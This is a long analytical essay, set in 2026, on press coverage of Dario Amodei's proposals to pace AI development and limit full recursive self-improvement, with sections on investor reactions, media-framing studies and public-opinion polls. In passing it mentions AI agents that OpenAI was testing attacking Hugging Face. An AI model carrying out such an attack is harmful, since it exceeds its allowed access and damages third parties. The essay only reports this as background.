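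Reports that Nvidia might invest in Anthropic made the motives even harder to separate. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* put the possible investment at up to $10 billion. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia would be an anchor investor, one that agrees to buy a large block of shares before the general sale. Nvidia had already pledged up to $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and up to $30 billion to OpenAI in 2026. Since Anthropic can spend the money on Nvidia's chips, part of it may return to Nvidia as revenue, an arrangement known as circular financing. The talks suggest that Nvidia did not expect Anthropic to stop buying, but a supplier might also invest to keep a customer it feared losing.

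Anthropic went ahead with its public offering in November, ten weeks after the essay. It sold about 6 percent of the company for about $100 billion, according to Roberts in *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public*.

Ynet asked in September whether the managers of a listed company could afford to put caution before revenue. Anthropic's new shareholders cannot outvote its managers. The Business Times explains that the founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the stockholder vote, and that a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. Suppliers have more leverage because Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, mostly for computing power, with about $70 billion due within a year. A long delay that reduced its revenue would make those bills harder to pay.

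### Checking promises against spending

Financial reporting is sceptical in a way that political coverage often isn't. Analysts ask which orders, contracts and training runs a company would change if it were serious about slowing down. Invesco was sceptical partly because Anthropic had kept its plans to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure. International Business Times pointed out that, a day after endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk said he was "highly confident" SpaceX would launch Nvidia-powered AI servers into space the following year.

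Spending is an imperfect test of whether a company is slowing AI development. Anthropic could slow down and still honour every contract by using more of the computers for safety research or existing customers. Spending totals are also hard to compare. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion of firm commitments since late 2025 and says the figure could nearly double if cancellable and planned contracts were included. Whether estimates include those contracts probably explains much of the gap between them.

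Mowshowitz found better evidence in the business plan. He reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core strategy is recursive self-improvement and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei, the chief executive, wants a speed limit on that process. He could still be sincere, since the limit would also bind those rivals, but investors were buying shares in a company that depends on the process he wants to slow.

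### The cost of an accident

Analysts estimated the effect of a slowdown on chipmakers much more carefully than the harm an AI accident could cause. The Straits Times includes Amodei's forecast of the damage AI agents could do, but the investors it quotes talk about spending, debt and share valuations. Ynet mentions that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing everyone above 10 percent. The article then turns to what slower training would mean for Nvidia's orders. Neither report combines the probability of harm with an estimate of its cost.

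The risk of human extinction is hard to price into shares because investors who correctly predicted it would not survive to profit. Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* acknowledges that the money at stake is trivial compared with extinction, then returns to discussing which shares people were buying.

Someone who owns a fund covering the whole stock market owns shares in Nvidia, but also in the banks, shops and hospital companies that a large cyberattack would damage. If a slowdown reduced Nvidia's sales, that investor might still gain if it also reduced the risk of such an attack enough. An article that covers only the lost sales leaves out this possible benefit.

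Business reporters considered accidents indirectly, as a political risk. In its article on Anthropic's listing, Hindustan Times warned investors that fear of AI, added to anger about jobs and electricity prices, could push politicians to temporarily halt development and freeze data centre construction. Such a freeze would hurt chipmakers far more directly than outside evaluation or a few extra months of testing would.

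## How does press coverage differ from what the experts proposed?

Researchers have sorted tens of thousands of articles to find out which dangers of AI journalists mention and whom they quote. Whether journalists describe a proposed slowdown accurately is a narrower question, and answering it requires comparing the articles with the proposal itself.

### What the large studies measured

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They analysed the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI in 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English (eight American, five British and five Indian). Media attention rose tenfold after the launch. Experts and political leaders became more central to the coverage, and AI became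 more closely associated with danger.

A program labelled each sentence with "semantic frames", which are much narrower than the frames Entman described. A semantic frame is a type of situation with roles to fill. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the program labels the situation as a warning and the artists as the people giving it. The researchers counted these labels to see how often AI appeared in a sentence about danger, and in what role. They also read a sample of sentences to see which dangers the journalists meant.

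The six months after ChatGPT's launch include the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of 30 May, so campaigners probably caused some of the increase in warnings. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes they found. Their method also cannot show whether a reporter described a proposal fully, because they analysed only sentences that mention AI by name. For example, an article might say that experts want to pause AI, then add in the next sentence that they would lift the halt once safety rules were ready. If the second sentence didn't name AI, the researchers did not analyse it.

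In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which dangers of AI the press reports. They sampled 42,853 English-language articles from national news sites in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and summarise the negative effects. It listed 47,731 negative effects from 16,312 articles, about 38 percent of the sample. To check how well the model picked out articles, one researcher read 300 of them, and the model's choices scored 0.82 against the researcher's, where 1 is perfect.

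They sorted the effects into six categories. Risks to society were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, content safety risks, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. The mix varied with the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

Existential risk ranked fifth of six in Allaham and colleagues' count of effects, which is evidence against Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' claim that news outlets give extinction more space than other AI risks. But the count doesn't measure how prominently each effect was covered. A front-page story about extinction might add one effect, while a short article about hiring software might add three. The sample also ends almost two years before the events of 2026.

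Both studies miss much of the paid press. Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites such as The New York Times, which they acknowledge may influence expert debate more than free sites do. Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve nearly three quarters of the articles on their final list because of paywalls, compulsory registration or missing pages.

Both teams measured coverage of AI in general. So did Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues in Sweden, who sorted opinion pieces by the kind of risk they discussed. None of the three studies checked whether journalists correctly reported what a pause would stop, for how long and on what conditions. A researcher could check this by taking a random sample of news reports on one proposal, listing the proposal's main elements, and having two people independently record which elements each report left out or changed.

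### One essay, nine reports

Amodei's essay of 30 November allows a small comparison between a proposal and its press coverage, because he published the full text and news outlets in several countries covered it within a day or so. The nine reports below are not a random sample, so they illustrate what can happen to a proposal in the news but not how often it happens.

Four of the nine articles come from news agencies. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) is an Associated Press report. The Business Times ran a Bloomberg report, and The Straits Times ran a Reuters report, a shorter version of which appeared elsewhere. Fortune magazine published *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The other four are from Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American site; Mynavi News, a Japanese site; Fraza, a Ukrainian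 site (*Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*); and AIAIAI.FYI, a site that summarises AI news (*Anthropic delays its next AI model*, 2026).

The table lists what each report says Anthropic delayed and whether the report includes four things readers need to understand and judge the essay.

| Report | What Anthropic delayed | Delay could be extended | Amodei rejects a pause | Wait before a new model helps build the next | Experts who criticise the proposals |
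|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | Training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Business Times | Release, later pretraining | Yes | No | 60–90 days | No |
| The Straits Times | Training | Yes | No | 14 and 60–90 days | No |
| Shorter Reuters version | Pretraining | Yes | No | 14 days | No |
| Nolan | Release, then training | Yes | Yes | 14 and 60–90 days | Critics of the company only |
| Common Dreams | Pretraining, in a quoted post | No | Yes | 60–90 days | Yes |
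| Mynavi News | Pretraining | Yes | Yes | 14 and 60–90 days | No |
| Fraza | Launch in the headline, pretraining in the text | Yes | No | 14 days | No |
| AIAIAI.FYI | Release | No | No | No | No |

Five of the nine reports omit Amodei's rejection of a pause, and only Common Dreams quotes experts who criticise his proposals. AIAIAI.FYI relied on Bloomberg, Fraza cites Reuters for some of its facts, and two of the reports are versions of the same Reuters story, so the nine do not reflect separate judgements about what to include. Timing may also help explain the lack of critics. Nolan's article appeared at 10:33 on the morning Amodei published his 4,000-word essay, when few experts could have read it and replied.

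Headlines about Anthropic differed between outlets. The Associated Press wrote that Anthropic was delaying training, Reuters wrote about a "speed limit", and Bloomberg's headline was about two chief executives who wanted to rein in advanced AI. Freedom Bunker wrote that Anthropic "halts" its next model and "wants everyone leashed". The newsletter Tech Trenches nonetheless claimed that "every outlet ran the same headline", namely that Anthropic was delaying its next AI model.

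### Training becomes release

The Bloomberg report in The Business Times begins by saying that Anthropic "has delayed the release of a new AI model" and explains much further down that the company had delayed pretraining. Nolan also begins with the release of the next model and turns to training in her second sentence.

Delaying a release keeps an existing model from customers, whereas delaying pretraining postpones the main work of building one. Readers who hear about a delayed release may conclude that Anthropic found something dangerous in a finished system, but Amodei described a decision to improve security before making one. The difference also matters for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a finished model in its own research without releasing it.

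The confusion could be innocent, since Amodei announced several delays at once. Besides the pretraining delay, the shorter Reuters version mentions that Anthropic had postponed the full internal deployment of another frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, those releases would wait until the company was better at flagging misuse. So Anthropic was holding back releases, but not of the model it planned to start training in January. Starting that model's training late will probably delay its release too.

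AIAIAI.FYI repeated the mistake and, based on it, told software teams to expect Anthropic's next release later than planned. It had checked the story "against 1 source", Bloomberg. Its summary did not mention training, so a reader could not have discovered the error from it.

Fortune gave the same article two titles. The title on shared links says that Anthropic paused "the release of its next AI model" and that its shares jumped. The headline on the page omits "release" and says the pause was to improve safety and security. People who saw only the link got the less accurate version and a different idea of what was important.

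### Blocking a dangerous model becomes pausing an industry

Amodei wants the authorities to be able to stop a company from training or using a model if the risk is unacceptable. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur kept this condition in a single clause, writing that regulators could act "where risks were deemed unacceptable".

Bloomberg's reporters wrote in The Business Times that Amodei wanted the government to be able "to temporarily halt development of advanced AI systems for safety reasons", which could mean every advanced system at once. Later in the article, they narrowed the description to any model too powerful to contain easily. AIAIAI.FYI used only the broader version and concluded that a leading company was "asking for rules that could pause its own industry".

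This conclusion has some basis, because if every company's model failed its tests, officials could stop them all. But neither outlet mentioned that Amodei opposes pausing AI development. Someone who read only the summary could easily think he favoured a pause.

In June, press coverage similarly changed the proposal in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI (quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's solution was a global agreement "to temporarily pause or at least slow down" the development of new models. The report turned an option to slow down into an agreement to do so, and it put pausing first.

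Scientific American referred to Anthropic's June proposal as "the call for a pause" when discussing the company's motives. Writers need a short name for a proposal they have already described, but the name causes problems when others repeat it without the description.

Counts of press coverage can easily miss mentions of the proposed power to block risky models. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a news aggregator's comparison of how outlets covered the November essay, lists only four outlets that reported this power and eight that reported the rise in Anthropic's share price. The list of four leaves out the Associated Press and Bloomberg, whose reports both mention the power, and Fox Business, which Semblen's own timeline credits with reporting it. Adding them makes it seven outlets against eight, which is little evidence that journalists cared more about the market.

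### Missing numbers and missing words

Some reports mention only one of the essay's two waiting periods, which are Anthropic's own 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants required by law. The shorter Reuters version gives only the 14 days, and Common Dreams gives only the 60 to 90. Fraza also leaves out the longer period and presents the 14 days as Amodei's proposal.

Häggström, who thinks 14 days is hopelessly short, imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. If Anthropic would otherwise have put each new model to work at once, six 14-day waits would add 84 days of delay, and six waits under the law Amodei wants would add 360 to 540. A report that includes only the shorter wait may lead readers to think Amodei wants almost nothing from the industry, while one that includes only the longer wait may lead them to credit Anthropic with more restraint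 than it has adopted.

Press coverage also tends to omit the word "full", although Amodei wants to prevent only *full* recursive self-improvement, with no people involved. Nolan reports that Amodei wants to limit recursive self-improvement, which she defines as using AI models to build more capable successors. By her definition, Anthropic already does this, and Amodei would allow it to continue after each wait.

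Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, based his criticism on this distinction. He objected that Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement but would let the industry "get dangerously close to the line", and he said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. His objection makes little sense to a reader who thinks Amodei wants to stop AI from helping to build AI at all.

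### Causes that Amodei did not give

Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan reported this and then described rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, though some experts dismissed them. The Business Times mentioned similar speculation. The rumours were newsworthy in themselves, and the next day, according to Semblen, Anthropic said it had broken one type of encryption, with no practical consequences for current security. But placing the rumours next to the denial suggests that they explain the delay, and neither article offers evidence of a connection.

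KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a local television report from San Francisco, follows the announcement with six incidents from July to September. These are relevant background, since such incidents helped convince Amodei that AI development should slow down. But the report attributes the hack of Hugging Face to ChatGPT, when the attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing. A viewer could easily think that the chatbot on their phone had done it.

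### A policy dispute becomes a quarrel

Freedom Bunker told the story largely as a fight between Amodei and people who disagreed with him. It quoted a joke in which Google "potentially achieves RSI" (recursive self-improvement) while "Dario" asks the government to stop it. The Google employee the site quoted had claimed to see only "early signs".

The headline quoted Brivael Le Pogam's insult, "Skynet with a press office". His more useful criticism was that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants those officials to follow a clear procedure. This partly answers the criticism, but a clear procedure could still give them too much power.

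Common Dreams contrasted Amodei with Sanders and Casar. It wrote that he had "stopped short of a full pause or ban", which makes his plan sound like an incomplete version of theirs, but he rejects a pause for reasons the article quotes. The article also described his plan as a way to slow "superintelligence", the term in the title of their bill, although the plan covers models at or near today's frontier.

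Yet this partisan article contained the most substantial expert criticism of the nine. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law research organisation, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them in Congress. He said the company had backed only one federal bill, an October draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. This evidence is more useful than speculation about Amodei's sincerity because readers can compare the draft with the essay. According to Semblen, David Sacks, who opposes the kind of regulation Bullock wants, said the draft used a lower threshold for frontier models than the essay implied.

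Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, questioned whether regulating individual models could work. They argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so tests could give "a stamp of approval" to companies that continue to do dangerous work.

Journalists also omit some caveats when they summarize critics. Bullock's post begins by calling the essay "very good" and ends by inviting Anthropic to prove him wrong, saying he would see the company as "a basically good actor again" if it put significant resources into supporting a strong bill. Common Dreams reproduced the whole post, but its own paragraphs repeated his accusation and left out his offer to change his mind.

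The press focused on a few people before this essay appeared. Ryazanov and his colleagues cite a study of 30 years of British and American news in which the ten most quoted AI scholars took up 70 percent of the space. Articles sometimes need to name people, because readers cannot judge a conflict of interest without knowing who made the proposal.

Reporters can also make people seem to agree more than they do. UA.News wrote in the page title of its explainer that OpenAI and Anthropic "call for a slowdown". Amodei had asked for one, while Altman and Brockman wanted to limit how capable AI becomes. The article explains the difference, but someone who saw only the title would miss it.

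### Did the experts invite these changes?

Some of the confusion comes from the experts' own wording. "Pacing" is an unusual verb for a policy, so reporters have to replace it with a more familiar one. In September, Amodei put two sentences in bold type. One was that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve AI, and the other was that "progress will still seem fast". A reporter with room for only one will probably choose the first, and readers may then expect a much larger change than Amodei intended.

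He wrote in the notes to the November essay that Anthropic's smaller research runs were continuing during the delay, another important qualification that was easy to miss there. UA.News and Mynavi News reported it, but the Associated Press, Bloomberg and Fortune articles left it out.

His comparisons do not always help either. He likened the waiting period to a control rod, which can slow a nuclear reactor or shut it down completely. "Speed limit," which Reuters used in its headline, was a better choice because it conveyed that development would continue.

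People can misread a proposal even when they quote it, as one blogger did with Anthropic's June sentence. He put "pause" in his title, ignored the words "option" and "slow", and remarked that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. Anthropic could have expected this, because "pause" had been familiar and controversial since the 2023 letter.

Amodei is less to blame for the other mistakes. His post on X said that Anthropic had "delayed pretraining of our next model", which gave journalists little reason to write about a release. He also explicitly called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" before he set out his five principles.

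Quoting that sentence still doesn't tell readers whether Amodei would accept a pause that every country joined, which is the question Zvi Mowshowitz raised. A journalist could ask Amodei, and his answer would help readers more than another report of who had criticised him.

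## Does coverage change what the public wants?

Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast before the heads of leading AI companies began to say so. The 2026 polls show how common that view is and how much the result depends on the question asked. They can't show whether news coverage is responsible, because people who read alarming stories about AI differ in other ways from people who don't. Researchers have therefore run experiments that randomly assign what people read.

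### Opinion before and after September 2026

In February 2026, about five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 63 percent of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The pace was about right for 19 percent and too slow for 2 percent, and 16 percent were not sure.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question from 24 to 28 September. By then Amodei had published his first essay, Trump had rejected a slowdown, and Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that 27 percent thought the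 pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

Opinion changed by one point in these polls over seven months of incidents and warnings. The comparison is rough because far fewer people in the September poll gave no opinion. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and against that figure the September result looks like a fall. Neither comparison suggests that alarm rose sharply.

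Other polls in 2026 varied more than that. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent saying "too fast" in early May. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll on 16 September in which half of voters said the same. With gaps that large between pollsters, a real change of a few points would be very hard to see.

A panel, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, avoids part of this problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 adults who answered in February or March and again in June or July. In the full samples, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, and the share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years fell from 42 to 39 percent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The second round ended on 19 July, before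 Amodei's essays and most of the coverage of the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot show how people reacted to either.

Opinion may have become more partisan. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press poll in September, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. Trump had called the alarm a hoax two weeks earlier, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the Annenberg researchers had already found a 24-point gap between the parties in the spring, when they asked whether the government regulated AI too little. The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the question, and comparing two polls that used different methods can't establish that Trump widened it.

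### Slower, but ahead of China

People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting companies to stop. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, days after Amodei's first essay. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely and most wanted to slow it down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

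Those last two answers are compatible if the American lead is large enough for the United States to slow down and stay ahead, as Amodei believes, or if China slows down too. But people may have answered each question without thinking about the other. A pollster could find out by asking whether they would still want a slowdown if it meant the United States would lose its lead.

In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China, but both groups put a high value on human control. These results give some evidence of which aim matters more to the public, but respondents rated each aim separately and didn't have to choose between them.

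In the Annenberg survey, only 5 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China", while 43 percent expected a negative one and nearly a third were not sure. Some may have taken a negative impact to mean that America falls behind, and others that the rivalry becomes more dangerous, so the result isn't clearly bad news for politicians who promise that AI will beat China.

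### What the question does to the answer

Wording can affect survey answers even when the policy stays the same. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 1,099 American adults rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer to "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" was 4.90. The average for the same statement beginning "I oppose" was 3.40, but it would have been 3.10 if the wording had made no difference.

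If people had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8, because someone who gives the first statement a 5 should give its opposite a 3. They add up to 8.30, evidently because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Support for the same policy is 4.90 when measured by the first statement and 4.60 when measured by the second with its scale reversed. Both scores are above the neutral point of 4, so the public still leans towards a slowdown, but the lean is a third smaller by the second measure.

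A Future of Life Institute poll shows a larger difference between two descriptions of caution. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. At least 37 percent must have supported both, although the first would let development continue and the second would stop it.

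In the full survey results, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52 percent of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular option in the same group. Some of them must have supported both. The subgroup is small, but the overlap suggests that people who support a policy on a list may not have ruled out its opposite.

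Respondents in that poll also read a description of superhuman AI before they answered. According to this description, such systems could design better AI, and many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. It included both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Some description was necessary because few people have a settled idea of what superhuman AI is, but the results show what people think after a short briefing from a group that campaigns for a prohibition. Thirty percent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, a stricter position than the group's own statement.

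In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25 percent would oppose one. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent in support. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

Poll sponsors have reasons to choose one wording over another. According to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), 72 percent of voters wanted to slow down AI development and use. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned that poll from YouGov, is an advocacy organisation that favours caution, as AI Impacts noted in its review of the 2023 surveys. AI Impacts added that some other sponsors, including Rethink Priorities, might also have agendas.

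In May 2025, Axios and the Harris Poll asked 2,123 adults about business priorities. They found that 77 percent wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", while 23 percent preferred rapid progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). This was the easiest question to agree with because the alternative involved rushing and risking mistakes. AURN News reported the result under the headline *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), which is a different opinion, since someone can want companies to be careful and still think they are going at a sensible speed.

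Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That doesn't necessarily mean they want to slow it down, since an AI enthusiast could give the same answer.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Opinion | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Support a pause on AI research | 51% |
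| August 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Slow down AI development and use | 72% |
| May 2025 | Harris Poll with Axios | Companies should go slowly and get AI right | 77% |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | 64% |
| September–October 2025 | The same poll | Develop AI slowly, with heavy regulation | 73% |
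| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| September 2026 | NORC with the Associated Press | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |

The table cannot show a trend because almost every row reports the answer to a different question. Support for caution was high in both 2023 and 2026, but it is hard to conclude much more.

### Slowing down and banning

Justin Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI separately from support for bans. Their slowdown scale combined the two statements about regulation with one about public campaigns. Their ban scale covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and AI systems with feelings or awareness. The survey ran from May to July 2023, soon after the pause letter.

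Average support was almost as high for bans (4.71) as for slowing down (4.79), although stronger measures usually lose supporters. This may be because the ban statements covered future systems, while the slowdown statements covered AI development in general, and people may find it easier to forbid something they have never used.

The two scales had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that one perfectly predicts the other. People who wanted a slowdown tended to want bans as well, with many exceptions. Conservatives were somewhat more likely than liberals to support bans, but no more likely to support slowing down.

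Seeing AI as dangerous was the best predictor of support for both a slowdown and bans. After adjusting for trust and demographic differences, a difference of one standard deviation in perceived risk (a typical amount of variation between respondents) was associated with a difference of about half a standard deviation in support for a slowdown and 0.59 in support for bans. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of a slowdown, but no less supportive of bans after accounting for perceived risk.

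The survey can't establish whether news stories that make AI seem more dangerous lead more people to support a slowdown. Someone who already dislikes AI may rate its risks highly and want to stop it even if no article has changed their mind.

### What an experiment adds

People choose their news partly according to what they already think. If a poll found that readers of stories about rogue AI were more likely than other people to want a pause, the stories might have persuaded them, or people who were already worried might have sought out such stories. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found in a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults that concern about AI was also associated with prior experience, gender and trust in science.

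In a survey experiment, researchers randomly decide who reads an article, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups then give different answers, the article is the likely cause.

Palm and colleagues ran such an experiment with the same survey. The 1,330 people were the control group and read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Another 829 read the definition and a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, headlined "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". A third group of 877 read a 405-word article on the same subjects with the opposite slant. For example, the first article promised personalised teaching, while the second warned that pupils might never learn to write.

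Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. These are the differences from the control group.

| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
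| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications? | No significant change | +0.31 |

The risks article lowered support for development by 0.67 points, almost three times as much as the benefits article raised it. That drop is about a ninth of the scale's six-point range, a substantial effect for one short text. Support for regulation rose much less. The researchers suggest that their articles worked partly because they combined several arguments in the form of real news.

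The comparison with the control group is less reliable because the researchers removed people who spent under 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read. Both groups of article readers faced the same rule, so this objection does not apply to the comparison between them. Their support for development differed by 0.91 points.

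The experiment did not test support for a pause. The last question in the table comes closest, but it concerns the release of applications and sets an impossible standard, that "all" future problems be understood. The risks article covered surveillance, jobs and mistakes, but not agents that escape control.

An earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues did mention human extinction, in a single sentence that also warned of dangers and disrupted lives. Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who saw no message, 55 percent among those who saw the negative sentence and 59 percent among those who saw a positive one. A passing reference to extinction seems to have very little effect on support, at least without an explanation of how it might happen. Many readers of news about Amodei's proposals would have seen a similarly brief mention.

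Some people also respond more than others. In a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko, cited by Bullock and colleagues, messages about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In Belgium, Kleizen and colleagues found that people's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI mattered more than the information the researchers gave them.

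### Does extinction distract from present harms?

DAIR and the critics of "technopanic" feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms such as discrimination and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk has this effect on readers. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to see headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits.

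Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger means worrying less about another.

Hoes and Gilardi's study does not settle the whole argument about crowding out, because it looked at readers, and the critics were also complaining about editors and legislators.

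### What one reading cannot show

In both sets of experiments, people read something once and answered within minutes. Outside a survey, they might forget a claim or hear it again from a friend. The measured effects could therefore fade, or they could build up when the same message arrives every day for a month, as it did in September 2026.

Individual opinions about AI are not very stable. In the Annenberg panel, the correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's future impact was 0.64. Many people changed their answers within a few months, even though the national totals barely changed. Some of these changes came from carelessness and others from reconsideration, and a single survey is not enough to distinguish them.

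Real coverage also includes replies. On 14 September, a reader could find Amodei's warning, Trump's "hoax" claim and Huang's complaint about a false choice in the same news report. Participants who read only the risks article saw no such replies. If opposing frames partly cancel out, experiments with one-sided articles will overstate the effect of news coverage. This might help explain why opinion moved so little in 2026, when both alarm and rebuttals were widespread.

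Neither set of experiments tested the race frame, the argument politicians use most against a slowdown. A useful test would randomly divide people into four groups and show them the same proposal to slow AI down, varying only who slows down. Two groups would read that the United States would slow down alone, and the other two that China would slow down as well, with inspections to check. One group in each pair would also read that China might take the lead.

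The comparison would separate two reactions that ordinary polls mix together. If the warning about China reduced support only when the United States would slow down alone, people would be responding to a strategic problem that an agreement could solve. If it reduced support equally for both versions, people might be reacting simply to the mention of a rival, whatever the proposal said.

### Votes against data centres

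Sanders told the Senate in December that the public was ahead of Congress, and he pointed to local votes against data centres. Votes have an advantage over polls because they have consequences and take some effort to cast. But the question on these ballots is whether a community wants buildings that use a lot of land, water and electricity, and the results don't show why people voted as they did.

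The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that 61 percent of likely voters in Georgia opposed building more AI data centres. The University of Georgia questioned 1,000 likely voters by telephone from 7 to 15 October. Opponents' main concerns were the environment, the quality of life of people nearby, and the use of water and electricity, not loss of control over AI.

Julie Durham, one of the Georgians the newspaper interviewed, jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend. She considers data centres "necessary evils" but does not want to see them as often as branches of the discount chain Dollar General. If she voted to limit construction, it would be because of the landscape.

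The Annenberg panel gives stronger evidence that people's views of data centres are separate from their views of AI. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49 to 61 percent, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. Views on AI's effect on the country and on AI regulation did not change significantly over the same period.

Heavy users of AI were also far less likely than people who never used it to expect its effect on the country to be negative (29 percent compared with 54 percent). But they were nearly as likely to oppose a data centre in their area (60 percent compared with 64 percent).

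Concern about neighbourhoods doesn't explain all of the opposition to data centres. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country and even more opposed them in their own communities. In the same poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, so some voters probably do oppose data centres as a way of objecting to AI. Only 33 percent saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, about half the share who opposed new data centres nationwide.

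Someone who wants AI to develop quickly may still vote against a data centre in their own county, and someone who wants a pause on training may vote for one because of the tax revenue. A ballot question would show what voters think of a pause only if it covered the training of more powerful models and specified when training could resume.

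## Do calls for a slowdown move share prices?

Nvidia's shares fell by a little over 3 percent on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Anthropic's rose by 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day of his second. Reporters connected both moves with the essays. But share prices change every day, so a researcher has to estimate how the shares would have moved without the essays before attributing either change to them.

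### How an event study works

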